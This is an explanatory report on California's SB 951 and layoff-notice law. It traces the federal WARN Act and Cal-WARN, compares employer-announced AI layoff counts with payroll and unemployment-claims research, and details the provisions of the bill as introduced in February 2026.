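# California SB 951 and Notice of Layoffs Caused by AI

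## Layoff notice law in California before the bill

California Senate Bill 951 (SB 951) is a 2026 law on layoffs caused by artificial intelligence (AI). The version that reached the Senate in February 2026 would have required 90 days' notice before AI or other automation displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was fewer. The Legislature dropped that requirement. According to the bill record in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), the version that became law on September 30, 2026, keeps the 60-day notice period and 50-employee threshold of the state's older layoff-notice statute, and adds a duty to identify layoffs that AI caused "in whole or in substantial part".

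The California Worker Adjustment and Retraining Act (Cal-WARN), which builds on a federal law, still determines who must give notice of layoffs, who must receive it, and what happens if notice isn't given.

### The federal WARN Act

That federal law is the *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act* of 1988. Members of Congress had been introducing similar bills since 1973, and the act became law without President Ronald Reagan's signature, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2013 primer, *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*. Its 60 days' written notice is meant to give workers time to look for another job or arrange training, and to give state and local agencies time to reach them with help. The act provides only notice. It funds no training, despite the word "retraining" in its title, and it bars federal courts from stopping a layoff.

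The act covers employers with 100 or more employees, not counting part-timers, or 100 or more employees of any kind who together work at least 4,000 hours a week. Employees count as part-time if they average fewer than 20 hours a week. Even full-time staff count as part-time if they have worked for the employer for fewer than six of the past twelve months.

Two kinds of event trigger the duty. The first is a plant closing, in which the shutdown of a site, or of a unit within it, causes 50 or more full-time employees to lose their jobs within 30 days. The second is a mass layoff, which must affect either 500 or more full-time employees at a site, or 50 to 499 if they make up at least 33 percent of the site's full-time workforce. A company with 1,200 full-time employees on one campus could therefore lay off 390 of them, or 32.5 percent, without giving federal notice. It could not avoid notice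 by splitting a larger layoff into batches, because the act adds together groups who lose their jobs at one site within 90 days, unless the employer can show that the causes were separate.

The act also lets an employer shorten the notice if the layoff was caused by business circumstances that it could not reasonably have foreseen. An employer may close a site before the full notice period ends if it was still seeking capital or business that might have kept the site open and believed in good faith that a public notice would prevent it from getting either. A natural disaster removes the duty to give notice entirely.

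No federal agency enforces the federal notice law. The Department of Labor can write regulations and answer questions, but it cannot investigate, so workers, unions or local governments have to go to court to enforce the law. There is some evidence that compliance suffers. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2003 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, matched layoff notices against federal data on layoffs and closings. It could tie only 717 of 5,349 notices to a specific event, and it found another 1,257 events that seemed to require a notice but had none on file. Based on those counts, employers appear to have given notice in a little over a third of the cases where the law required it, though the figure is old and this kind of matching is rough.

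### What Cal-WARN covers

California added its own statute in 2002 through AB 2957, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's analysis, *SB 617 (Arreguín)* (2025). The main difference from the federal act is that California applies its size threshold to a single facility rather than the whole company. The Labor Code, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* (2025), defines a "covered establishment" as an industrial or commercial facility that employs 75 or more people or has done so within the past 12 months. Part-timers count if they have worked there for at least six of those 12 months.

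Three events at such a facility require notice:

- a mass layoff, which is a layoff of 50 or more employees within 30 days, whatever share of the workforce they are;
- a "termination", which is the statute's word for closing the facility or substantially closing it, however few people work there by then;
- a relocation of all or nearly all of the operations to a place 100 miles or more away, again regardless of the number of jobs involved.

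Separate provisions cover employers who move a call center to a foreign country.

Cal-WARN has no 33 percent test, so the campus in the earlier example would have to give notice in California for 390 layoffs, or even for 50. People often call Cal-WARN the stricter of the two laws for this reason, and it mostly is, but some closings require notice only under the federal act, so an employer has to check both. For example, if a national chain with well over 100 employees closes a California site that has 60 full-time employees and never had more, it must give federal notice because the closing eliminates more than 50 jobs. Cal-WARN does not require notice because the site never reached 75 employees.

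Cal-WARN defines a layoff as a separation "for lack of funds or lack of work", without specifying why the work is lacking, so losing a job to software would seem to qualify. The law therefore covered large AI layoffs before SB 951, as long as at least 50 people at one facility lost their jobs within 30 days, but the state could not distinguish them from other layoffs.

### Who gets the notice, and what is in it

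The employer must give written notice to the employees who will be affected and to the Employment Development Department (EDD). It must also notify the area's workforce development board and the chief elected officials of the cities and counties where the event takes place. The EDD is the state agency that runs unemployment insurance and job programs, and the workforce board plans job services for its area. Federal law does not require notice to a workforce board, requires notice to only one local government, and lets the employer notify a union in place of its members.

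EDD mainly receives notices, which employers email to it, and posts a running list of them every Tuesday and Thursday, according to the California Employment Development Department's *FAQs WARN*. After EDD processes a notice, the local board contacts the employer to offer "rapid response" sessions, often on site, about unemployment benefits, job searches and training.

For most of its history, Cal-WARN used the federal list of what a layoff notice must contain. According to the California Employment Development Department's guide for employers, *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN)*, the employer must give the address of the site, a contact person, the date of the first separation and the schedule for the rest, and the job titles affected, with the number of people in each. The employer must also state whether the job losses are permanent or temporary and whether the whole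 plant is closing. If there is a union, the notice must include its details and whether senior workers may "bump" junior ones out of their jobs.

The notice does not have to state the cause of the layoff. The federal act does require an employer who gives less than 60 days' notice to explain briefly why the notice is short, but not why it is cutting jobs. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026) identified this gap when the committee considered the bill. Existing law required advance notice of certain mass layoffs but did not require employers to identify those driven by AI or automation.

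### Which layoffs are exempt

Cal-WARN does not require notice for seasonal workers who knew when they were hired that the job was seasonal and temporary. It also exempts layoffs at the end of a particular project, but only in broadcasting, film, and on-site construction, drilling, logging and mining, and only if the workers were hired with the understanding that their jobs would end with the project. A software team laid off after a product launch is therefore still entitled to notice if the layoff is large enough.

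An employer does not have to give notice when "a physical calamity or act of war" makes the layoff necessary. California also has a version of the federal exception for companies seeking capital, but it requires more paperwork. The employer must submit its records with an affidavit signed under penalty of perjury, and state officials must agree that the conditions are met. This exception covers closings and relocations but not mass layoffs.

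Federal law allows shorter notice for unforeseeable business circumstances, but California law does not. An employer that suddenly loses its biggest customer may be able to give shorter notice under federal law but would still owe the full 60 days under state law.

### Remedies and enforcement

Under section 1402 of the state's Labor Code, an employer that fails to notify its employees owes each of them back pay, at their final rate or their three-year average, whichever is higher. It also owes them the value of lost benefits, including medical bills the company plan would have paid. Justia's *2009 California Labor Code* (2009) reprints the section, and the 2026 committee analysis describes the same remedies. Liability covers the period of the violation, up to 60 days or half the number of days the person worked for the employer, whichever is shorter.

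The half-the-days limit can reduce what employers owe recent hires under federal law, which also entitles those workers to notice. It should seldom matter in California, because Cal-WARN covers only employees with at least six months in the job, and half of six months is about 90 days, more than the 60-day maximum.

Failing to notify EDD and the local officials carries a different sanction, a civil penalty of up to $500 for each day of the violation. The employer avoids this penalty if it pays employees what it owes them within three weeks of ordering the layoff. The back pay can be much larger than the penalty. Over 60 days, the penalty would total at most $30,000, regardless of the number of workers, while 50 workers each earning $1,000 a week would have a claim to roughly $430,000 in back pay, before benefits.

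In effect, an employer can pay instead of giving notice, at about the cost of the wages it would have paid anyway. Any voluntary payments are deducted from what it owes. A court may also reduce the penalty if the employer looked into its obligations in good faith and had reasonable grounds to think it was complying.

Under California law, workers, their representatives and local governments can sue for themselves or for everyone in the same position, and a court may award attorney's fees to a plaintiff who wins. The federal act lets a court award fees to whichever side wins, which makes a weak case riskier to bring.

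Unlike its federal model, Cal-WARN also has a public enforcer. The Labor Commissioner, who enforces California labor law, can examine an employer's books and records under Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1406*. Since January 1, 2023, a 2022 bill, AB 1601, has also allowed the commissioner to investigate alleged violations of the notice rules, order temporary relief while a case is pending, and issue citations, according to the law firm LCW. EDD does not enforce the rules and refers complaints to the Department of Industrial Relations, the commissioner's parent agency.

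An employer is liable for back pay and the $500 penalty if it fails to give notice to the people and agencies listed in subdivision (a) of section 1401. The required contents of the notice are in other subdivisions, so it is unclear what an employer would owe, if anything, for a notice that arrived on time with an item missing or wrong. That uncertainty affects any law that adds items to the notice. The Labor Commissioner's authority covers the notice requirements of section 1401 generally, so the commissioner seems the more natural route for a complaint about missing or wrong items.

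### AB 1356: more time and more workers

The first serious attempt in recent years to lengthen the notice period was AB 1356, a 2023 bill by Assemblymember Matt Haney that grew out of the technology layoffs of 2022. Twitter laid off 3,700 employees that November. The bill's sponsors said that another 4,400 people who worked at Twitter through contractors also lost their jobs, without the protection of Cal-WARN. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1356 (Haney)* (2023), they argued that the law had not kept up with how companies staff themselves.

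The bill would have raised the notice period from 60 days to 90 and extended notice to labor contractors' employees who had worked for the client company for at least six of the past 12 months. It would have let a group of locations anywhere in the state count as one covered establishment. It would also have stopped employers from offering pay they already owed under Cal-WARN as "severance" in return for a signed waiver of legal claims, a practice that laid-off technology workers had reported experiencing.

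Supporters of the longer notice period cited household finances. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights of the San Francisco Bay Area, more than a third of Californians lacked the savings to cover three months of necessities. The California Chamber of Commerce replied that more notice could hurt the workers it was meant to help. It argued that employers required to name the affected workers 90 days ahead would be partly guessing, and would name too many for fear of leaving someone out. Some of those workers would then quit jobs that were never going to be cut.

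The objection has some merit. Neither the federal act nor its regulations penalize an employer for giving notice of a layoff that doesn't happen, so an employer risks little by naming too many people but can owe 60 days' pay to those it leaves out. Excess notices could explain why the auditors had trouble matching notices to layoffs, but poor data or employers giving notice when they didn't have to could explain it equally well. The objection also applies to any notice period, including 60 days, and the Chamber's letter gave no figures for how much less accurate employers' guesses are at 90 days than at 60.

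Haney agreed in July 2023 to cut the notice period to 75 days, and the bill went to the governor in that form. Governor Gavin Newsom (2023) vetoed it on October 8, citing two reasons. First, client companies might face liability for their subcontractors' employees without the information to know that those jobs were at risk. Second, a statewide definition of "covered establishment" would cover chains, such as restaurants, whose layoffs were unrelated and far apart, while Cal-WARN was meant to protect local communities from a local shock.

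In his veto message, Newsom resisted widening who is covered. He was not rejecting 90 days' notice, because the bill had already been changed to require 75, and he did not object to that number. He urged Haney to work with the administration on another version.

### SB 617: more information, same rules

The next change, SB 617, kept the law's coverage and timing the same. In early 2025, Alameda County's workforce development board found recurring gaps in the notices it received, which slowed its efforts to contact employers and arrange help, according to the Alameda County Social Services Agency's *Governor Signs SB 617 into Law, Expanding Worker Protections in Mass Layoffs* (2025). The county took a proposal to State Senator Jesse Arreguín, and the resulting bill passed the Senate 36 to 0. It had no opposition on file when the Assembly's labor committee took it up in July, and Newsom signed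 it on October 1, 2025.

Since January 1, 2026, every Cal-WARN notice has had to state whether the employer plans to coordinate services, such as rapid response, through the local workforce board, through another organization, or not at all. An employer that chooses to coordinate services must arrange them within 30 days of the notice. The notice must also include a working email address and phone number for both the board and the employer, a set paragraph describing what the boards offer, and information on CalFresh, the state's food assistance program (Section 1401, as reproduced by FindLaw, 2026).

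Employers don't have to provide any services and may lawfully answer "not at all." In *California Expands State WARN Act Obligations*, a note for employers, Heller and Wilger predicted that some companies would give that answer for convenience, because arranging services in advance might mean telling the board about a layoff before the notices went out. They also noted that the statute does not specify whether the copies for EDD and local officials need the new material, and advised including it in all of them.

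SB 617 passed easily where AB 1356 had failed. The most likely reason is that it only required employers to add a few lines to a document they already had to send. The Office of Senator Jesse Arreguín's *Governor Signs Law to Aid Employees Impacted by Mass Layoffs* already listed fears of AI replacing jobs alongside tariffs, hiring freezes and immigration raids as reasons to worry about unemployment. But the new lines only covered where laid-off workers could turn for help, and an employer filing in January 2026 still had no duty to give the reason for the layoff.

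## How employers came to cite AI for layoffs, 2023 to 2026

When California legislators took up SB 951, they had no official count of the jobs that AI had eliminated. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in July 2026 that "policymakers lack reliable data about when, where, and how" AI was contributing to layoffs and hiring freezes. The committee took its national figure, 54,836 layoffs attributed to AI in 2025, from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers hire to help laid-off workers find new jobs. The firm counted 142,393 in the first eleven months of 2026.

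Those numbers are based on the reasons employers gave for their layoffs. Economists have used payroll and unemployment records to try to determine whether AI actually caused the layoffs.

### How Challenger compiles its count

Challenger publishes a monthly tally of the job cuts that US employers announce. According to HR Dive, Challenger's staff use public statements and government filings. CME Group (2026), an exchange operator, describes the source as layoff data from state labor departments. The tally therefore probably draws partly on Cal-WARN notices. But those notices did not give a cause, so the reason for a California layoff had to come from another source, such as a press release or a memo to staff.

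Challenger, Gray & Christmas' monthly tally of job cuts depends on a few hundred announcements, so a single large employer can change the total. *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) counted nearly 450 separate layoff plans that month, totaling 153,074 cuts, or about 340 per plan on average.

The firm then sorts the cuts by reason. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) lists 28 reasons, from bankruptcy to tariffs, and the rows add up to the year's total of 1,206,374, so each job appears under only one reason. If an employer mentions AI, weak demand and a merger in the same announcement, Challenger has to choose one row or split the jobs among several, and it doesn't explain how it decides.

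### The AI count from 2023 to November 2026

Challenger's AI figures start in 2023. The December 2025 report says the firm first tracked AI as a reason for layoffs in 2023, while Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) for November says employers first cited AI in 2023. If the firm wasn't tracking AI before then, it could have missed earlier cases. The 2026 figures below come from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) and from Challenger's own summary by Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*.

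| Period | Cuts citing AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 together | 16,989 | 1,483,035 | 1.1% |
| 2025 | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 4.5% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

AI's share of job cuts jumped in 2026 partly because the total fell, but also because employers cited AI far more often. In 2025 Challenger attributed 293,753 cuts to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government, and nothing on that scale followed in 2026. Without the DOGE cuts, AI's share in 2025 would still have been only 6 percent.

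The number of job cuts that employers attributed to AI varied widely from month to month. Employers explicitly blamed AI for 75 cuts in the first half of 2025. They blamed it for 31,039 in October 2025 alone, according to Paoli (2025), and for 142 in December. In 2026, AI's share of cuts rose from 7 percent in January to 25 percent in March, when it was the most cited reason, as Trading Economics reported. The share reached 40 percent in May, or 38,579 cuts, according to eWeek's *AI Is Now the Leading Reason Employers Cite for Layoffs* (2026). The monthly figure had fallen to 1,265 by October, then rose to 20,992 in November. AI systems did not get worse between May and October, so these swings probably reflect which large employers happened to announce cuts in a given month.

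Some of the growth in 2025 may also come from a change of label. Challenger has a separate category, "Technological Update (possibly AI)". HR Dive reported that technology-related reasons other than explicit mentions of AI accounted for about 20,000 cuts in the first half of 2025, and Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, suspected that some of these were AI layoffs. The category's total for the whole year was 20,219, so employers hardly used it after June, when they began to cite AI in large numbers. Even if all 20,219 cuts belonged under AI, the 2025 AI total would be about 75,000, and the count for the first 11 months of 2026 would still be almost twice as high.

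### What the count leaves out

Challenger counts announced job cuts, some of which are planned over several years. In November 2026, Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and it named AI among the reasons. That month Challenger recorded 16,807 cuts at consumer products companies, the most for the industry since at least 2012, and 15,790 cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, up from 1,380 a year earlier. The company's plan probably accounts for much of both figures, but many of the jobs will exist for years. Some may also be far from Ohio, because Challenger assigns cuts to either the place of the layoff or the company's headquarters, depending on the announcement. The count also includes early retirements and some cuts that never happen.

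Employers announced 137,050 job cuts in California from January to November 2026, a fifth of the national total. Challenger's year-end tables don't show how many California cuts employers attributed to AI, because they list cuts by state and by reason separately.

People also tend to read the count as a measure of what caused layoffs. Challenger's wording encourages this. Its December 2025 report described AI as "responsible for" 54,836 planned layoffs, then in the next sentence used the weaker "cited" for the total since 2023. The committee's analysis of SB 951 repeated the stronger wording, but Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) noted that the count reflects the reasons employers gave in their announcements and doesn't independently measure what drove each cut.

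### What companies said

In early 2024, UPS made the largest layoffs in its 116-year history. Chief executive Carol Tomé said that new technologies, including AI, had helped make them possible. Salespeople, for example, could use machine learning to put together proposals without asking the company's pricing experts. A UPS spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers and that executives had not explicitly linked it to the layoffs on their investor call, according to Fortune (2024). Whether these count as AI layoffs depends on which statement one uses.

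Jack Dorsey, the founder and chief executive of the payments company Block, was much more direct two years later. On February 26, 2026, he explained on X why the company was cutting about 40 percent of its staff. He wrote that "the intelligence tools we're creating and using, paired with smaller and flatter teams," had made a new way of working possible, and that this change was speeding up. He also wrote that Block was not in trouble, because its gross profit was growing, it was serving more customers, and its profitability was improving.

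Few chief executives have attributed a layoff to AI as openly as Dorsey did, but his statement leaves the cause partly unclear. He named both the tools and flatter teams, and a company can remove layers of management without AI. The passage that the committee quoted also does not specify which jobs the tools can now do, or whether they could already do them when the layoffs began. If a form had asked about the cause, Block might accurately have denied that AI was the whole cause, but Dorsey's post would have made it hard to deny that AI was a substantial part of it.

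At other companies, AI led to layoffs mainly because it was expensive. According to the committee's analysis, Oracle laid off 30,000 people in late March 2026, roughly 18 percent of its global workforce, to help pay for AI infrastructure. Reuters had reported earlier that month that Meta was planning cuts that could affect 20 percent or more of the company. Meta wanted to offset its spending on AI infrastructure, but it also expected AI-assisted workers to be more efficient. An Oracle employee could fairly blame AI for being laid off even if no AI system had taken over the job. But SB 951 was aimed at positions that AI replaces or automates, which doesn't seem to include jobs cut purely to free up money for data centers.

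Amazon gave a different reason when it announced 16,000 layoffs in January 2026, saying that it needed to make decisions faster. In October 2025 it had cut about 14,000 corporate jobs, which chief executive Andy Jassy called "not even really AI-driven", according to *The AI Layoff Taxonomy*, a blog post that compares companies' explanations. Reporters still described the October cuts as AI layoffs. That month, Challenger's count of job cuts attributed to AI jumped to 31,039. Challenger's year-end report doesn't list the employers behind each reason, so readers can't check whether the count includes Amazon's jobs.

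By November 2026, companies outside the technology industry were also citing AI. The insurer Allstate named it as a factor in its job cuts, in a month when insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record. Andy Challenger told reporters that consumer product makers and insurers were now tying AI to long-term plans for how they organize work. Employers can overstate AI's role as well as understate it. In a Resume.org survey of 1,000 hiring managers, which the committee cited, 59 percent said they emphasized AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes.

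### Evidence from payroll and hiring records

Economists can look at which jobs are disappearing instead of relying on employers' explanations. According to a Brookings review of the research, they usually score each occupation by how much of its work AI could do, or by how much people already use AI for it, and then compare employment in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations. If AI is replacing workers, employment should do worse in the high-scoring, or "exposed," occupations.

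*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) applied this method to records from ADP, a large payroll company. It sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, those firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month.

They found no sign of widespread displacement. Employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, it rose by 4 percent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the rest. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

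The researchers also found that the gap came mainly from reduced hiring, not from employers pushing young workers out of exposed jobs at a higher rate. After 2022 young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the decline was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. A company that stops recruiting junior programmers doesn't lay anyone off, so it has no Cal-WARN notice to file.

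How much of this is due to AI is less certain. Across occupations, employment of young workers grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth. The difference shrank to about 9 points when the researchers adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, and to 8 points, no longer statistically significant, when they also adjusted for remote work and sensitivity to interest rates. Something else could have hurt the job market for graduates. Adjusting for the share of graduates could also remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks and in college.

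Two further problems are that exposed and less exposed occupations were already following somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. However, the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, with no similar pattern where they mostly use it as an aid, a difference that interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as early, descriptive indicators and not as estimates of what AI caused, which seems about right.

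Other research broadly supports both findings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, that found no discernible relationship between AI and overall employment, and a British study that found firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, also points to weaker hiring of young workers exposed to AI in both the US and the UK. These findings are compatible because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the employees in the ADP sample, so even a large decline among them hardly affects the total.

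### California's unemployment claims

In June 2026, EDD launched California's own dashboard on AI and employment, using its unemployment insurance records. An executive order that Governor Newsom signed in May had given the department 90 days to do so. EDD built the dashboard with the California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California. Ben Hyman, a senior researcher at the lab, said at the launch that there was a lot of speculation about AI and job loss but "very little evidence", according to Route Fifty's *California has started to track AI-related job loss* (2026).

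*Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) counts unemployment claims by how exposed each applicant's last occupation is to AI. Applicants choose that occupation from a list, and the researchers give each occupation an exposure score. Occupations in the top quarter, such as software developer and customer service representative, have "high" exposure. Those in the bottom quarter, such as heavy truck driver and nursing assistant, have "low" exposure.

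The researchers found no statewide surge in claims from exposed workers after ChatGPT's release. Apart from the pandemic spike, claims from the high-, middle- and low-exposure groups moved roughly in parallel from 2019 to May 2026. High-exposure occupations accounted for 30.3 percent of claims in 2023 to 2025, compared with 27.8 percent in 2017 to 2019, but the researchers found no statistically significant increase in the share.

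Claims did rise after 2022 among college graduates in high-exposure occupations, and they were still elevated in May 2026. Claims from exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area, and in industries such as information and professional services, were also still elevated. Technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring boom during part of this period, which could explain some of the rise. The researchers consider that explanation less convincing for claims in 2025 and 2026, but they do not conclude that AI was the cause.

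They also tested whether unemployment claims could reveal AI layoffs. They looked at the major layoff announcements with the most plausible links to AI and found clear spikes in claims from high-exposure workers afterward. The method can therefore detect AI layoffs when they are large enough, but through May 2026 there were too few to show up in the statewide figures.

The California results don't necessarily contradict the ADP study, because the two measure different things. The California claims data leave out new graduates who have never been hired, and many young people who lose a job but haven't worked long enough, or earned enough, to qualify for benefits. The data therefore miss much of the group in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the largest effect. They also miss self-employed people and anyone who finds new work before applying.

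Later updates have not changed the statewide result. The three-month average of claims from high-exposure occupations was about 49,800 in October 2026, down from 50,500 in September, according to California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026).

### Announced reasons and measured employment

By late 2026, employers were attributing a fifth of their announced cuts to AI, while the broad employment statistics showed little effect. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor-data firm Lightcast, told *Human Resources Director* in October that despite stories about AI replacing workers en masse, "we are not seeing that in the labor data".

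Announced job cuts are hard to compare with changes in employment. In November, US employment fell by 6,000 and unemployment fell to 4 percent, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Employers announced 75,321 cuts that month, including the 20,992 for which they cited AI. But the 6,000 is the net loss after counting jobs added, and some of the announced cuts will take years to carry out.

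The US has roughly 160 million payroll jobs, so the 142,393 cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2026 equal less than 0.1% of the total. Even if AI had caused every one of them, and all had already happened, the national figures would barely change. Magrini's point is therefore a good answer to the claim that AI is replacing workers en masse, but it doesn't show whether Block or Allstate described its own layoffs accurately.

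A rough calculation suggests that AI layoffs in California could also easily go unnoticed in data on unemployment claims. If AI's share of announced cuts there matched the national 21 percent, the state would have had some 28,000 AI cuts from January to November 2026, or about 2,600 a month. The true number could be higher, because California has many technology companies, or lower, because Challenger sometimes attributes a company's cuts elsewhere to the location of its headquarters. EDD receives between 50,000 and 65,000 claims a month from high-exposure occupations, depending on how the researchers measure exposure. On one of these measures, claims rose by 2,200 in July, which California Policy Lab judged to be within the range of recent fluctuations.

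A notice for each layoff would give the state information that neither Challenger nor the tracker can provide. Cal-WARN notices already include the site, the dates and the number of people in each job title. If employers also had to state whether AI was a cause, EDD could count reported AI layoffs by occupation and county. Researchers could repeat Hyman's test on every reported AI layoff, not just the ones that made the news. Because EDD also runs unemployment insurance, it could in principle find out whether workers who lose their jobs to AI stay unemployed longer than others.

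Employers would still report the cause of a layoff themselves, and they may not disclose that it was AI. Giella (2026) reported in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that none of New York's notices cited AI in the year after the state added a question about it. Because of Cal-WARN's 50-employee threshold, California's notices would also miss most smaller layoffs, as well as entry-level jobs that employers stop filling.

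## The bill as introduced in February 2026

The first version of SB 951 would have covered both smaller layoffs and jobs that employers stop filling. Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, a Democrat from Colton, introduced it on February 2, 2026. The California Federation of Labor Unions, the state's umbrella organization for unions, was its sponsor, the term in California for an outside group that proposes a bill and campaigns for it.

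Reyes's bill would have created the California Worker Technological Displacement Act, a law separate from Cal-WARN with its own definitions, notices and penalties. Reyes changed parts of the text on March 26, two weeks before the first committee hearing, and some of those changes narrowed the bill considerably. CalMatters reproduces both versions.

### Employers and workers

The text that Reyes introduced in February covered employers with "any number of workers", now or in the past 12 months. An early law firm summary, Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings and 90-Day Notice* (2026), incorrectly said that this text set a minimum of 75 employees and amended Cal-WARN.

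The bill defined an employer as anyone who employed a worker or who controlled the worker's pay, hours, working conditions or access to work, whether directly or through an agent. A warehouse that set the shifts of staffing-agency workers would probably have been their employer, along with the agency. The definition also included public bodies such as the state, cities, counties and school districts, while Cal-WARN applies only to an "industrial or commercial facility". In March Reyes added the state's two public university systems and its community college districts.

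The bill defined a worker as anyone the employer had employed or contracted for at least six of the past 12 months. This included part-timers and independent contractors, but not interns, volunteers or most seasonal workers. Cal-WARN has the same six-month rule but covers only employees.

The February text also required notice before an employer ended a contract "for workers or services" because of AI or other automation. A retailer that canceled its contract with an outsourced call center and used a chatbot instead could have had to give notice. This was close to what Newsom had objected to in AB 1356, the 2023 bill that could have made client companies liable for subcontractors' employees. The retailer would at least have known it was canceling the contract, but not necessarily how many of the call center's staff would lose their jobs.

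In March, Reyes removed contract terminations as a trigger for notice but left independent contractors in the definition of "worker". This made it unclear when a contractor would get notice, because the only remaining trigger was the elimination of "employment positions", which a contractor may not hold.

### Technological displacement

In the February text, "technological displacement" meant the elimination of positions within any 12-month period, or a cut in hours equal to at least 25 percent of the workforce's total time. At a company where everyone works 40 hours a week, cutting each person's week by ten hours would have qualified, even if nobody lost a job. In March, Reyes removed the part about hours.

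The February bill covered a job loss only if the introduction of AI or other automated technology caused it "in whole or in substantial part". The March text raised this to "in whole or primarily" and required that the technology replace or automate the positions. Jack Dorsey had credited both AI tools and flatter teams for Block's layoffs, so under the March wording the company could have argued that AI wasn't the main cause. An Oracle employee laid off to help pay for data centers might have had a weak case under the February wording but would have had none under the March wording.

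The bill used California's standard definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. It did not define "other automated technology", which could include a self-checkout machine or a robotic arm. In that respect, the bill was about automation in general, although supporters and critics mostly discussed AI.

### The 90-day notice and its trigger

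The bill would have required employers to give 90 days' written notice before a displacement that affected 25 or more workers or 25 percent of the workforce, whichever was less. Eliminating ten jobs would have triggered the requirement at an employer with 40 workers, and eliminating one would have triggered it at an employer with four. For employers with 100 or more workers, the threshold was 25 workers, which is 0.25 percent of the workforce at a company with 10,000.

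The 12-month window mattered about as much as the low threshold. Suppose a company with 500 workers eliminates three support jobs a month as its AI tools improve. It would never reach Cal-WARN's threshold of 50 layoffs in 30 days, but it would reach SB 951's threshold of 25 in the ninth month, after 24 people had left. The bill did not explain whether the company should have given those 24 people notice too. The company could have done so only if it had planned the year's cuts in advance instead of deciding month by month.

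The bill also did not define "workforce". If it meant the staff of one site, a chain that replaced three of the 12 people in one shop with self-checkout machines would have had to give notice. If it meant the whole company, a large chain could have replaced three people in each of eight shops, 24 in total, without giving notice.

### What the notice had to contain

The notice would have gone to the affected workers, EDD, the local workforce board, and the chief elected official of each city and county where the displacement took place. In March Reyes amended the bill to send the notice to all members of the city council and the county board of supervisors instead of the chief elected officials.

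Some of the contents were familiar from Cal-WARN, such as the site, a contact person, the dates, and whether the change was permanent. The new items were:

- the number, classification and location of the layoffs that were "substantially due" to AI;
- the job functions that AI would take over;
- the AI system or other technology, and whoever "developed, sold, or leased" it;
- the employer's purpose and justification for using it;
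- from March, whether workers could retrain for other jobs at the company.

A bank that automated its call center with one company's software, running on another company's AI model, might have had to name both. With enough such notices, EDD could have worked out which products were replacing which jobs. Naming a vendor could also put an employer in breach of contract, and the law firm Ogletree later advised companies to check whether their agreements allowed it. The justification would probably have been less useful, since an employer could have complied by writing "efficiency".

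The items required in the notice did not quite match the conditions for giving notice. An employer that replaced workers with machinery other than AI had to give notice, but three of the items (the layoffs, the job functions and the justification) covered only AI. After March, notice was due only if AI was the primary cause, but the notice still counted layoffs "substantially due" to AI.

### The right of first bid and the ban on discharge

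Two further protections applied only to employers with more than 100 workers. The first gave each worker affected by a displacement a "right of first bid" on other positions with the employer. The phrase suggests that the employer would have to consider displaced workers before anyone else, but the bill's one sentence on the right did not require the employer to hire them, even if they were qualified. It also did not specify which positions were included or what should happen if several displaced workers wanted the same job. Fisher Phillips took the right to last for the notice period, which is a reasonable guess, but the bill set no end date.

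The second protection barred the employer from discharging an affected worker for 90 days after giving notice. This would have prevented an employer from announcing a displacement and then finding other grounds to dismiss workers early. Neither the February nor the March text made an exception for misconduct. Read literally, both would have barred an employer from firing a worker for stealing during the 90 days.

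A more basic weakness was that the ban's 90 days began when the employer gave notice, so the ban never started if the employer didn't give notice.

### The hiring disruption notice

The bill would have required a second notice, the "technology hiring disruption notice", when an employer reduced or stopped hiring because of AI or other automation. The employer would have sent it to the same agencies and officials as the first notice, but not to workers, since nobody was losing a job. The bill did not require employers to send this notice in advance, and it set no minimum number of positions.

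Its contents were similar to the displacement notice's, but the employer also had to report how many positions had been filled at some point in the previous quarter and would now stay empty because of the technology.

This part of the bill best fit the payroll evidence that young workers were losing ground mainly through reduced hiring. But the count covered only jobs that someone had recently held. A growing company that would once have added 20 junior programmers but now added none would have had no vacated positions to report.

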